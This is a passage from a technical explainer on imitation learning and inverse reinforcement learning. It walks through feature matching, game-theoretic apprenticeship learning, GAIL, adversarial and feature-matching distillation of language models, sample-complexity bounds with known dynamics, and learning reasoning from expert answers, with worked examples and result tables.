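5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection, and go back to step 3.

The learner uses the dynamics to solve the MDP in step 4 and to compute the totals of its own policies in steps 2 and 5. It uses the recordings only to estimate μ_E, so the expert never has to demonstrate anything the learner can find out by simulation.

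Step 3 is a small piece of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm guesses a reward that would explain why the expert behaved unlike any of the learner's policies. If the guess is wrong, the resulting policy usually overdoes whatever the guess rewarded, and that policy then rules the guess out. Abbeel and Ng call this the max-margin version because the computation is the same as for a support vector machine, a standard method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap.

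Once the margin is at most ε, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert's value, whatever the true weights are. Which policy that is depends on the unknown weights. The designer can choose a policy from the collection and needs to examine at most k + 1 of them. Alternatively, the algorithm can compute the mixture of policies whose average totals lie closest to μ_E, and draw one policy from it before each run. The mixture's value is within ε of the expert's for every set of weights.

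Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of rounds of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)),

and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls at most ε short of the expert's if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With 64 features, a 5% chance of failure and an allowed error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the second formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the experiments needed far fewer. Neither formula contains the number of states, because the learner only has to estimate k averages from the demonstrations.

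### A courier with three policies

Abbeel and Ng's projection version is simpler and doesn't need a solver for step 3. It keeps a single point, the closest it has come to μ_E so far, and uses μ_E minus that point as the weights. When the planner returns a new policy, the algorithm draws a line from the current point to the new policy's totals and moves the point to the place on that line nearest to μ_E.

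Suppose a delivery robot learns from a human courier who makes three deliveries and one pickup each round, so μ_E = (3, 1). The planner can find three policies. Policy A makes four deliveries and no pickups, (4, 0). Policy B makes no deliveries and four pickups, (0, 4). Policy C makes one of each, (1, 1). The learner starts from C.

| Round | Current point | Weights | Distance to the expert | Best policy under the weights |
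|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | A |
| 2 | (2.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | B |
| 3 | (2.58, 0.68) | (0.42, 0.32) | 0.53 | A |

The expert makes two more deliveries than C and the same number of pickups, so the initial weights reward only deliveries, and A scores highest, with 8. The nearest point to the expert on the line from C to A is 60% of the way along, at (2.8, 0.4). This point has fewer pickups than the expert, so the next weights favour pickups. B now scores 2.4, while A and C each score 0.8, so the learner moves about 8% of the way from this point towards B.

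Progress then slows because the algorithm zigzags between A and B, and another round only reduces the distance to 0.47. The closing optimisation is over all the policies together, so it finds the answer immediately. Using A on 75% of runs and B on 25% gives 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (3, 1), which matches the expert's totals. The max-margin version would have stopped as soon as it had A, B and C, since no weights can separate the expert from all three.

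The averages match, but no single round looks like the courier's. On three rounds out of four the robot ignores every pickup, and on the fourth it delivers nothing. The algorithm also hasn't found the courier's reward. If (3, 1) is the best the courier can do, deliveries and pickups must be worth the same, because otherwise A or B would be better. None of the three weight vectors in the table treats them equally. Abbeel and Ng say their guarantee comes from matching the totals and doesn't depend on recovering the reward, so the weights are a poor basis for planning anywhere else.

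### The grid and the highway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The learner could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves sent it in a random direction instead. The grid was divided into 64 square regions with one feature each, and on average only about six of them carried a reward. The expert followed the optimal policy, and the learner knew the dynamics exactly. When the learner also knew μ_E exactly, the projection version approached the expert slightly faster than the max-margin version over 30 rounds.

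The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying actions:

- Repeat the expert's action in any cell where a recording shows one, and move at random elsewhere.
- In each region, choose among the four directions as often as the expert did there.
- In each region, always take the expert's most common direction.

The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two methods that used one rule per region started out better than cell-by-cell copying but never reached the expert's level, because a good route sometimes requires different moves within one region. Telling the algorithm which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, further reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

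This test suited the algorithm because the true reward was a weighted sum of the listed features and the rival methods were crude even for 2004. Abbeel and Ng also scored the algorithm by the best policy in its collection, judged on the true reward, which a designer with an MDP\R doesn't have. Still, the result shows why matching the expert's feature totals can take less data than copying its actions. A few runs reveal which regions the expert heads for, and the planner can then compute how to get there from any of the 16,384 cells.

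The second test was a highway simulator. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could only choose among three lanes and the verges on either side, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Fifteen features described the car's position across the road and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 states per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the share of time steps with a collision and the share spent in the right lane.

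| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
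| Right lane nasty: drive on the verge, return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The learner reproduced dangerous driving as faithfully as careful driving, and in the nasty style it spent slightly more time in collisions than the expert did. The algorithm does not distinguish features the expert seeks out from features the expert ought to avoid. A designer who wants a safe car has to train it on a safe driver or add a limit on collisions.

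The weights make sense here, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The middle-lane driver hit cars about as often as the nasty right-lane driver, but the weight on collisions was close to zero for the middle-lane driver and clearly positive for the nasty one. This fits a driver who didn't care about crashing and one who was trying to crash.

Two minutes of driving per style is very little evidence, and the match was rough in places. The nasty teacher spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent only 32%. The test also had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could report how similar the driving was but not how good it was.

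### A game against the weights

Suppose the delivery robot's planner could also find a policy D that averages 3.5 deliveries and 2 pickups, beating the courier on both. The final optimisation would still return a mixture that averages 3 deliveries and 1 pickup, because only those averages are at distance zero from the courier's.

Syed and Schapire's one-sided standard, which requires the learner to do at least as well as the expert on every feature, can use D. They treat the search as a game between two players. The learner picks a mixture of policies, and an adversary picks nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The learner's payoff is its value minus the expert's under those weights, and the adversary tries to make that payoff as small as possible.

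The learner can always get at least zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the result is the same whichever player moves first, so suppose the adversary does. Once the adversary has chosen the weights, the learner has an ordinary MDP to solve, and its best policy is at least as good as the expert's.

There are far too many policies to write out all the payoffs. Syed and Schapire's algorithm instead plays the game repeatedly and adjusts the weights by multiplication:

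1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Solve the MDP for the current weights and compute the resulting policy's feature expectations.
3. For each feature, rescale the learner's lead over the expert to a number g between 0 and 1, and multiply the weight by βᵍ, where β is slightly less than 1. Then divide the weights by their sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return a mixture that uses each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

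The weights shift towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the expert. With equal weights on deliveries and pickups, D is the best policy, with a score of 2.75. It leads the courier by 0.5 deliveries and 1 pickup, so weight moves towards deliveries. When deliveries carry more than 0.8 of the weight, A scores higher than D. But A makes no pickups, so weight moves back towards pickups. After many rounds, the mixture is about 80% D and 20% A, which averages 3.6 deliveries and 1.6 pickups. The robot is then 0.6 ahead of the courier on each feature, so it does better whatever the true weights are, as long as neither is negative.

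This algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows with ln k, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's grows with k ln k. The difference arises because this algorithm updates its weights by multiplication, which takes only about ln k steps to go from k equal weights to nearly all the weight on one feature. For 64 features and the same allowed error as before, the proofs guarantee success after about 17,000 rounds for the game and 56,000 for feature matching. For 6,400 features, the numbers are about 35,000 and 8.6 million. Each round involves solving an MDP, so needing fewer rounds saves a lot of computation, at least in theory. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations is lower too, but they believe the same analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

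The two methods behaved very differently in a driving simulator with features for speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. One teacher drove at top speed and ignored collisions, having 1.1 per second. Feature matching copied both the speed and the collision rate, while the game kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Another teacher drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Feature matching reproduced these numbers exactly, while the game produced a car that drove at medium speed without crashing or leaving the road.

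Syed and Schapire also ran the game without an expert, by setting μ_E to zero. The learner drove at medium speed and never collided or left the road, just as it had with the bad teacher. So the bad teacher apparently contributed nothing, and the good driving came from what the designers had put into the features. The fast teacher made the learner more dangerous than having no teacher, because the learner had to be at least as fast as the teacher and couldn't slow down to avoid the remaining crashes.

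The advantage therefore depends on knowing the sign of each feature. Designers who are unsure of a sign can list the feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The learner then has to do at least as well as the expert on both versions, which means matching the expert on that feature. If designers do this for every feature, the value of the game falls to zero and the learner only imitates the expert.

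### A classifier in place of the feature list

Both algorithms miss anything the designer left off the list, as with the route past the school. In 2016, Ho and Ermon removed the need for a list with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a neural network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

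The classifier D takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner. Training alternates between two players with opposite aims for the expression

E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The classifier tries to make it large and the policy tries to make it small. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect states and actions.
2. Adjust the classifier so that it separates these better from the expert's.
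3. Treat log D(s, a) as a cost and improve the policy by one small step of reinforcement learning.

For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the learner's and expert's occupancy measures. If the learner brakes in some state three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 there and the cost, log D, is about −0.29. If the expert brakes three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the cost is about −1.39. The learner therefore lowers its cost by braking more often in states where the expert brakes more often than it does. When the two occupancy measures are equal, D is ½ everywhere and changing the policy no longer lowers the cost.

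With an ideal classifier, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are the same. A real network has limited capacity and tends to give similar scores to similar states, so the learner doesn't have to avoid every state that happens to be missing from the recordings. The classifier can also detect that the expert never drives past a school, if the state includes schools.

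GAIL relies less on the dynamics than the earlier algorithms do. It never solves an MDP completely or calculates with transition probabilities. It only needs to run its policy and observe the resulting trajectories, either in a simulator or in the real environment.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and with neural-network versions of feature matching and the Syed–Schapire objective on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were policies trained on the true cost, and each demonstration contained about 50 steps. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a humanoid learning to run, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60%. The two methods with linear features did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant", which shows how much they depend on the list of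 features. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a simple arm to a target.

GAIL needs fewer demonstrations because it interacts more with the environment. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as many steps in the environment as it took to train the experts from the true reward. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, but a physical robot might wear out before training finishes. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning, which requires no interaction with the environment.

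### When the classifier wins too easily

The policy learns only if the classifier scores better and worse behaviour differently. When the classifier is almost certain about everything the learner does, the costs of different actions are nearly equal, a problem researchers call saturation. For example, if one action gets a D of 0.9999 and a better one gets 0.9998, their costs differ by only 0.0001, compared with 0.22 for values of 0.5 and 0.4.

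Engineers often have recordings of people moving and want a humanoid robot to move in a similar style. Converting the human poses to the robot's body can produce feet that slide or sink into the floor, or movements that need more strength than the motors have. A classifier can then distinguish the converted recordings from the robot's own movements because the recordings are physically impossible, in which case its scores don't measure style.

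Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, dealt with this by changing what the classifier compares. They trained two policies side by side in simulation, one to follow the human recording frame by frame as closely as the robot's body allowed, and the other to do the actual task. The classifier compared runs from these two policies, all of which obeyed the simulator's physics. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics card, running 8,192 simulations in parallel. A real 42-kilogram humanoid then kept the intended style while walking, recovered from disturbances, climbed boxes of different heights and did a forward flip on command. As a similar precaution, *Booster Lab* (2026) includes simulated robot runs alongside human demonstrations in its expert data.

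These robots learn from written rewards as well as from the expert. *Learning Roller-Skating Motions of Humanoid Robots Based on Adversarial Motion Priors* (Cheng, 2026) used written rewards for speed, posture and safe contact, and a classifier only for the style of the skating strokes. This division is sensible because speed is easy to measure, while a natural stroke is hard to put into numbers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, task rewards also helped limit mode collapse, in which a policy reproduces only a small part of the demonstrated behaviour. If the pressure to match was too strong, the two policies could match each other while neither performed its task.

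### Imitating a language model from its text

For language models, practice requires only computation, and the expert is often a commercial model that provides replies but not probabilities. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small open models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from about 200,000 of its replies. Their classifier was a second language model that scored whole replies. They trained it to score GPT-5-Chat's replies above the small model's, and used its score as the small model's reward.

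On a test set of chat prompts, adversarial training raised GPT-4o's ratings of a 14-billion-parameter student from 50.0 to 52.1. A student trained by cloning the same teacher replies scored 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. Human judges also preferred the adversarial students to the cloned ones in most comparisons. The adversarial student outscored its teacher, so it was not an exact copy. Its replies averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329, and GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so length may account for some of the gain.

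The training took about 30 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Ye and colleagues first cloned the teacher for one pass through the data while training the classifier. Without this warm-up for the classifier, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain cloning. With it, the student scored 50.8.

They also tried freezing the classifier, which turns the method into ordinary optimisation of a fixed, learned reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This didn't happen in thousands of steps when the classifier kept learning. The student had been optimised to exploit an error in the frozen classifier, and continued training corrects such errors as they begin to be exploited.

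A classifier that keeps learning also keeps changing the reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student that used to invent facts and now refuses to answer. If the classifier is trained only on the latest replies, it is no longer trained to recognise invented facts, and the student may start inventing them again. The researchers therefore took half of each training batch from earlier comparisons. Compared with training on fresh replies alone, this raised students' results by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points, and the classifier's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

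When the student is nearly as good as the expert, a different problem arises: a classifier that sees one answer at a time can do little better than chance at telling whose it is, so the reward becomes noisy. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, instead gave the classifier an expert answer and a student answer to the same question, and allowed a tie as a verdict. Their students learned to reason by training on expert answers, without a program to check the results. On a puzzle in which four given numbers must be combined to make 24, they did nearly as well as students trained with such a program.

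If every expert text is labelled good and every student text bad, even a stable classifier may learn to recognise the expert's style rather than good reasoning. To counter this, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds student reasoning that reaches the expert's answer to the good examples, and expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad ones.

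Training the student against a classifier may be unnecessary. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the student's replies once, before any training, and then trained the student to prefer the teacher's replies to those. This method matched or beat Ye and colleagues' in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. It assumes that the teacher's replies are nearly always better than the student's, which is plausible for GPT-5-Chat and a small model but not for two models of similar ability.

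Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, went back to fixed features, with a network supplying the list. They took a frozen copy of the language model and used its internal activations as the features φ of a text. The student writes several continuations of a prompt, and each one, ŷ, receives the reward

2φ(ŷ)·(φ(y) − average φ of the student's other continuations),

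where y is the continuation in the data. The part in brackets is the expert's features minus the learner's, which is how Abbeel and Ng's projection version sets its weights. The difference is that the student takes one small step per round, where the older algorithm solves the whole MDP.

In tests on programming and translation, this method did better than cloning and about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. It also predicted held-out text better than either. The method avoids training the student against a changing classifier, but it can match only what the frozen activations represent. If they don't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that looks similar, the student can match every feature and still write code that fails.

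## How much it helps to know the dynamics

A learner that uses the dynamics should need fewer demonstrations than one that only clones the expert. Researchers have worked out how many fewer for problems small enough that every state can be listed.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied the worst case in 2020. Their expert never randomises but may follow a different rule at every step. There are S states, a run has H steps, each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner gets N demonstrations. The shortfall is the expert's expected return minus the learner's, so it can't exceed H. Without the dynamics, the best shortfall any learner can guarantee is of the order of

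SH²/N,

and cloning achieves it. Questioning the expert during N practice runs does not improve this rate. For a learner that knows the exact transition probabilities and starting states, their algorithm MIMIC-MD guarantees a shortfall of at most the order of

min{H√(S/N), SH^1.5/N}.

With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constant factors, cloning loses 50 out of a possible 100 and MIMIC-MD loses 5. The table shows how these losses change with the number of demonstrations. It also includes a third learner, which knows the dynamics and matches how often the expert visited each state. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) say that GAIL corresponds to this third learner in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*.

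| Demonstrations | Cloning | Matching visit counts | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 (the maximum) | 22 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

A learner needs 100,000 demonstrations to reduce the shortfall to 5 if it doesn't know the dynamics, and 10,000 if it does. Using the dynamics crudely can be worse than ignoring them, since matching visit counts does worse than cloning after about 500,000 demonstrations. A good expert helps more than knowing either the dynamics or the rewards. A learner with five actions that observes rewards but has no expert needs about ten million runs to reach the same shortfall, according to the rate the 2021 paper quotes for standard reinforcement learning, √(H³SA/N), where A is the number of actions.

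Cloning often does much better than this worst case, which requires an expert whose rule at one step reveals nothing about its rule at the next. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning loses much less when one network covers all the steps and can represent the expert. Knowing the dynamics then can't help as much. DAgger has a better guarantee than the worst case because it assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes.

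For experts who randomise, Rajaraman and colleagues could not show that knowing the dynamics improves the rate at all.

### Copying on the map, steering off it

A clone acts exactly like the expert as long as it stays in states that the demonstrations cover at the same step. At any one step, the chance of meeting a state that no demonstration covers is at most about S/N, which is 0.5% in the example. By step t, the chance of having met one is at most about St/N, or 50% by the last step. If errors compound so badly that the clone earns nothing from then on, summing these chances over the H steps gives the H² in the rate.

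A learner that knows the dynamics can do something better than guess in those states. It can compute where each action leads and choose actions that bring it back to where the expert would have ended up, much as a driver who has missed a turning can use a map to rejoin the route. MIMIC-MD does this in four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Wherever the first half shows the expert's action in a state at a given step, copy that action.
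3. Call a run "off the map" once it has entered a state that the first half doesn't cover. In the second half, count how often the expert is off the map at each step, in which state, and with which action.
4. Use the dynamics to compute the same frequencies for the learner's possible policies. Choose the policy whose frequencies differ least from the expert's in total.

The second half is necessary because the first, by definition, contains no off-map runs. The learner and the expert act alike on the map, so the learner can do worse than the expert only if their off-map frequencies differ.

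MIMIC-MD has a better rate because it has to match only the off-map part of the expert's visits. When a learner uses N runs to estimate how a total probability p is spread over S states, the error is of the order of √(S/N) × √p. A learner that matches all the expert's visits has p = 1, so its error is about 0.07 at every step. For the off-map part, p is at most St/N at step t, so MIMIC-MD's error is at most of the order of S√t/N. This is 0.05 at the last step, compared with 0.5 for the clone, and adding it up over the run gives SH^1.5/N.

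The usual loss for cloning, maximum likelihood, can't distinguish a policy that steers back to the recorded states from any other policy that copies the recorded actions. All of these policies make the recordings equally likely, whatever they do in other states.

The 2020 paper left open whether a computer could solve the optimisation in step 4 efficiently. The 2021 paper rewrites it as a convex problem, solvable in time polynomial in S, H and the number of actions. But the algorithm still has to list every state, so it is better suited to navigating a small grid than to driving a car from camera images.

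### Why the loss still grows faster than the horizon

Knowing the dynamics exactly does not, in general, make the loss grow only linearly with H. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2021 that with three or more states, and N at least 6H, every learner has some problem on which it loses at least the order of H^1.5/N with constant probability. The exponent of 1.5 on H is therefore the best possible. How the worst case depends on S is less certain. In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, the known lower bounds show only that a loss of about 0.5 is unavoidable in the worst case, while MIMIC-MD guarantees a loss of at most about 5.

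The proof uses a problem that can be pictured as four rooms. A walker waits in room one, with a 1 in N chance of moving to room two at each step. In room two, the expert picks a red door to room three or a blue door to room four, and the walker stays in the chosen room forever. Room three gives a reward of 1 per step. The expert's choice of door depends on the step and follows no pattern.

On average, about one demonstration reaches the doors at any given step, so for more than a third of the steps no demonstration shows which door the expert takes. The learner knows where both doors lead, but it can't tell how often the expert ends up in room three. The unknown choices behave like coin tosses and partly cancel, so the uncertainty about that frequency after H steps is about √H/N instead of H/N. This uncertainty affects the reward at every later step, so the total uncertainty in the reward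 is about H^1.5/N.

Always taking the red door is unsafe because the learner isn't given the rewards, so it can't tell whether room three is the good one. If the rewards were reversed, visiting room three too often would be a mistake.

This puzzle is much easier if the expert always acts optimally, because such an expert has no reason to alternate between a good door and a bad one. For the four-room problem, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose loss grows almost linearly with H when the expert is optimal. For any problem with three states, known dynamics and a reward only at the last step, another algorithm reduces the loss to about 1/N, however long the run is. Without the dynamics, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case. It remained an open question whether that assumption gives linear growth for every problem with known dynamics.

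### When fitting a reward is the same as fitting a policy

Rates that depend on the number of states aren't useful for language models, which have too many possible states to count. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a result that doesn't depend on that number, comparing two ways of fitting a reward to demonstrations. Both use the bonus for randomness, β times the policy's entropy, which gives each candidate reward r a single best policy, π.

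The first method, maximum likelihood, chooses the reward whose best policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. It is cloning with a restricted set of policies. The second method, min-max IRL, underlies GAIL and several other algorithms. It chooses the reward that minimises

(best achievable total of reward and bonus) − (average total reward in the recordings).

When the dynamics are deterministic, the two methods choose the same reward from the same recordings. The proof is short. Write V(s) for the best achievable total of reward and bonus from state s onwards. The best policy satisfies

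β log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ).

If the next state is certain, E[V(sₜ₊₁)] is simply V(sₜ₊₁). Adding up the equation over a run then cancels every V except the first, which leaves

−β Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = V(s₁) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).

The left side is β times the likelihood loss. The right side is the min-max loss, because V(s₁) is the best achievable total from the start.

With random dynamics, each step leaves a correction of V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)], which measures luck. Suppose a traffic light is green or red with equal probability, and V is 4 at a green light and 2 at a red one. If 60 out of 100 recorded drives meet a green light, the average V is 3.2 instead of the expected 3, so the min-max IRL and maximum likelihood losses differ by 0.2. Min-max IRL compares the expert's recorded totals with a policy's expected total, so the driver's luck with the lights affects its loss. The maximum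 likelihood loss depends only on what the driver did at each light.

The corrections average out to zero, so the two methods agree given unlimited demonstrations. The min-max loss is easier to minimize because it is convex in the reward, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The likelihood loss is generally not convex when the dynamics are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can run efficiently in that case and also need as few demonstrations as possible.

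A second equivalence holds for all dynamics. Cloning with any set of policies is the same as min-max IRL with candidate rewards β log π(a|s), one for each policy π in the set. With these rewards, the entropy bonus exactly offsets each policy's expected reward, so every V is zero and no correction remains.

### What follows for language models

Adding a token has a deterministic result, so the first equivalence applies to text. However, the starting state is a randomly drawn prompt, and that draw also needs a correction. The correction disappears if the learner computes its best achievable total on the same prompts that the expert answered.

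Training a network to predict an expert's next token already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, the one whose candidate rewards are the network's own log-probabilities. Inferring a reward from that class and then optimising it with the same entropy bonus would take more computation and, in theory, produce the same model.

A driver who drifts can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a language model that writes a wrong word can't get back to the expert's reply unless it can delete. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that text has tree-shaped dynamics, in which different texts never merge. The model can write "no, that's wrong" and carry on, but the demonstrations probably don't cover the resulting state, and the dynamics don't indicate how good that state is.

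IRL may still be useful for language models despite the equivalence, which compares a class of rewards with exactly the policies those rewards induce. If the designer allows only rewards that are weighted sums of d features, the learner chooses from far fewer policies than a large network can represent, and the squared error in its weights falls roughly as d/N. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, IRL is preferable when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning is preferable when the policy is simple but no candidate reward produces it. The theorem also assumes that both methods find their exact minimum, which training a large network doesn't guarantee.

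### Judging can be easier than producing

In practice, training a language model on its own outputs often beats copying, even when both start from the same data. This is puzzling, because a model can't learn anything new about people by sampling from itself. Swamy and colleagues studied this using human preferences instead of demonstrations. They proved that here too, when the reward and policy classes match, learning a reward from the preferences and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

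They then trained small models to summarise posts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) throughout. DPO takes two texts and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. The first learner applied DPO to pairs that people had compared. The second used the same comparisons to train a reward model, wrote 25 summaries per post, and applied DPO to the ones that the reward model ranked best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second learner's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap was about the same at every dataset size they tried.

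One explanation for why known dynamics help is that judging behaviour can be simpler than producing it. In a maze, a judge only needs to recognise that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples may be enough to learn that. A policy needs the right direction in every cell, and most recordings show only a few cells. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, a learner can find a simple judge first and then search only among the policies that are best for some simple judge. This search is possible because a learner that knows the dynamics can compute a policy from a judge without further examples.

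The explanation has to account for the judge and the policy being the same kind of network, trained on the same data. A policy's log-probabilities behave like the value of each action, which includes the consequences of everything that comes later. With a reward for the finished text, the search has to work out those consequences. The reward and the policy contain the same information, but getting from the reward to the policy takes a hard optimisation.

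Swamy and colleagues tested this in several ways. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. The researchers then tried tasks where judging shouldn't be easier. For two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when they used a score that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. To predict that score, a judge would have to know the person's summary by heart, and could then simply write it out.

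They could also rule out the simpler explanation that the second learner just had more text to train on, because nearly tripling its prompts barely improved the results. The evidence is good for summarisation, but it comes from one task and small models, and another language model did the judging. The explanation also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, but none of the experiments reached that point.

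### Learning to reason from an expert's answers

Two projects tested whether practice also helps when the data is an expert's answers and no program checks the results. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with RARO, their method of comparing student and expert answers in pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Countdown is the make-24 puzzle, and DeepMath is a collection of varied mathematics problems. The "best alternative" is the best of three other methods that learn without a checking program.

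| Task and model size (parameters) | Before training | Cloning | Best alternative | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

RARO gets most of the benefit of a checker on Countdown, where simple arithmetic is enough to check an answer, and less on DeepMath, where checking can be as hard as solving the problem. This fits the idea that practice helps most when answers are easy to judge. On poetry, which has no checker, GPT-5 picked the largest RARO model's poems over the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for cloning.

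Part of the gain comes from letting the student reason before it answers. The demonstrations contain answers but no reasoning, so cloning teaches the model to answer at once, while the RARO student could write up to 2,048 tokens first. On Countdown, RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles with 256 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096, while cloning solved 40.7% however many tokens it had. Cloning can't easily be adapted to use the extra tokens, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that might lead to it, and there are far too many to add up.

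The method is also sensitive to how the critic is trained. When the critic did not keep training on earlier answers, the smallest model's score on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as cloning.

The other project, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning, so the cloned model also produces reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the reasoning once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of correct answers for cloning and then for the best of these three versions of R-AIRL.

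| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | MedReason (medical questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 50.6 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 69.2 |

R-AIRL does better in seven of the nine cases, but only its gains in arithmetic are clearly larger than the margins of error. Choosing the best of three versions also makes the method look slightly better than it is. The gains may be clearer in arithmetic partly because people wrote those demonstrations, while language models wrote the others.

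The claim that R-AIRL needs no verifier is also only loosely true. For arithmetic problems with one correct answer, training the critic to favour reasoning that reaches the expert's answer amounts to using an answer key, which the method would not have for an essay.

More detailed feedback often made results worse. When the critic scored every token, Qwen2.5 got only 38.4% of the arithmetic problems right, far fewer than with cloning. In another run, the learned reward rose but accuracy did not. The critic was more reliable for scoring complete attempts. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points.

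### When the dynamics are only roughly right

A simulator of a car or a robot is never exact. Suppose that for every state and action, its probabilities for the next state are within a total variation distance of δ from the true ones. If the same policy runs in the simulator and in reality, the chance of any event at step t differs by at most (t − 1)δ between the two. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the policy's value can therefore differ by at most

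δ × H(H − 1)/2.

For 100 steps, this is about 5 if δ is 0.001 and about 50 if δ is 0.01. In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, the smaller error could add a loss as large as MIMIC-MD's whole shortfall, and the larger one could cancel the whole benefit of knowing the dynamics. This is the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction, but the loss again grows with the square of the horizon, this time because of errors in the simulator.

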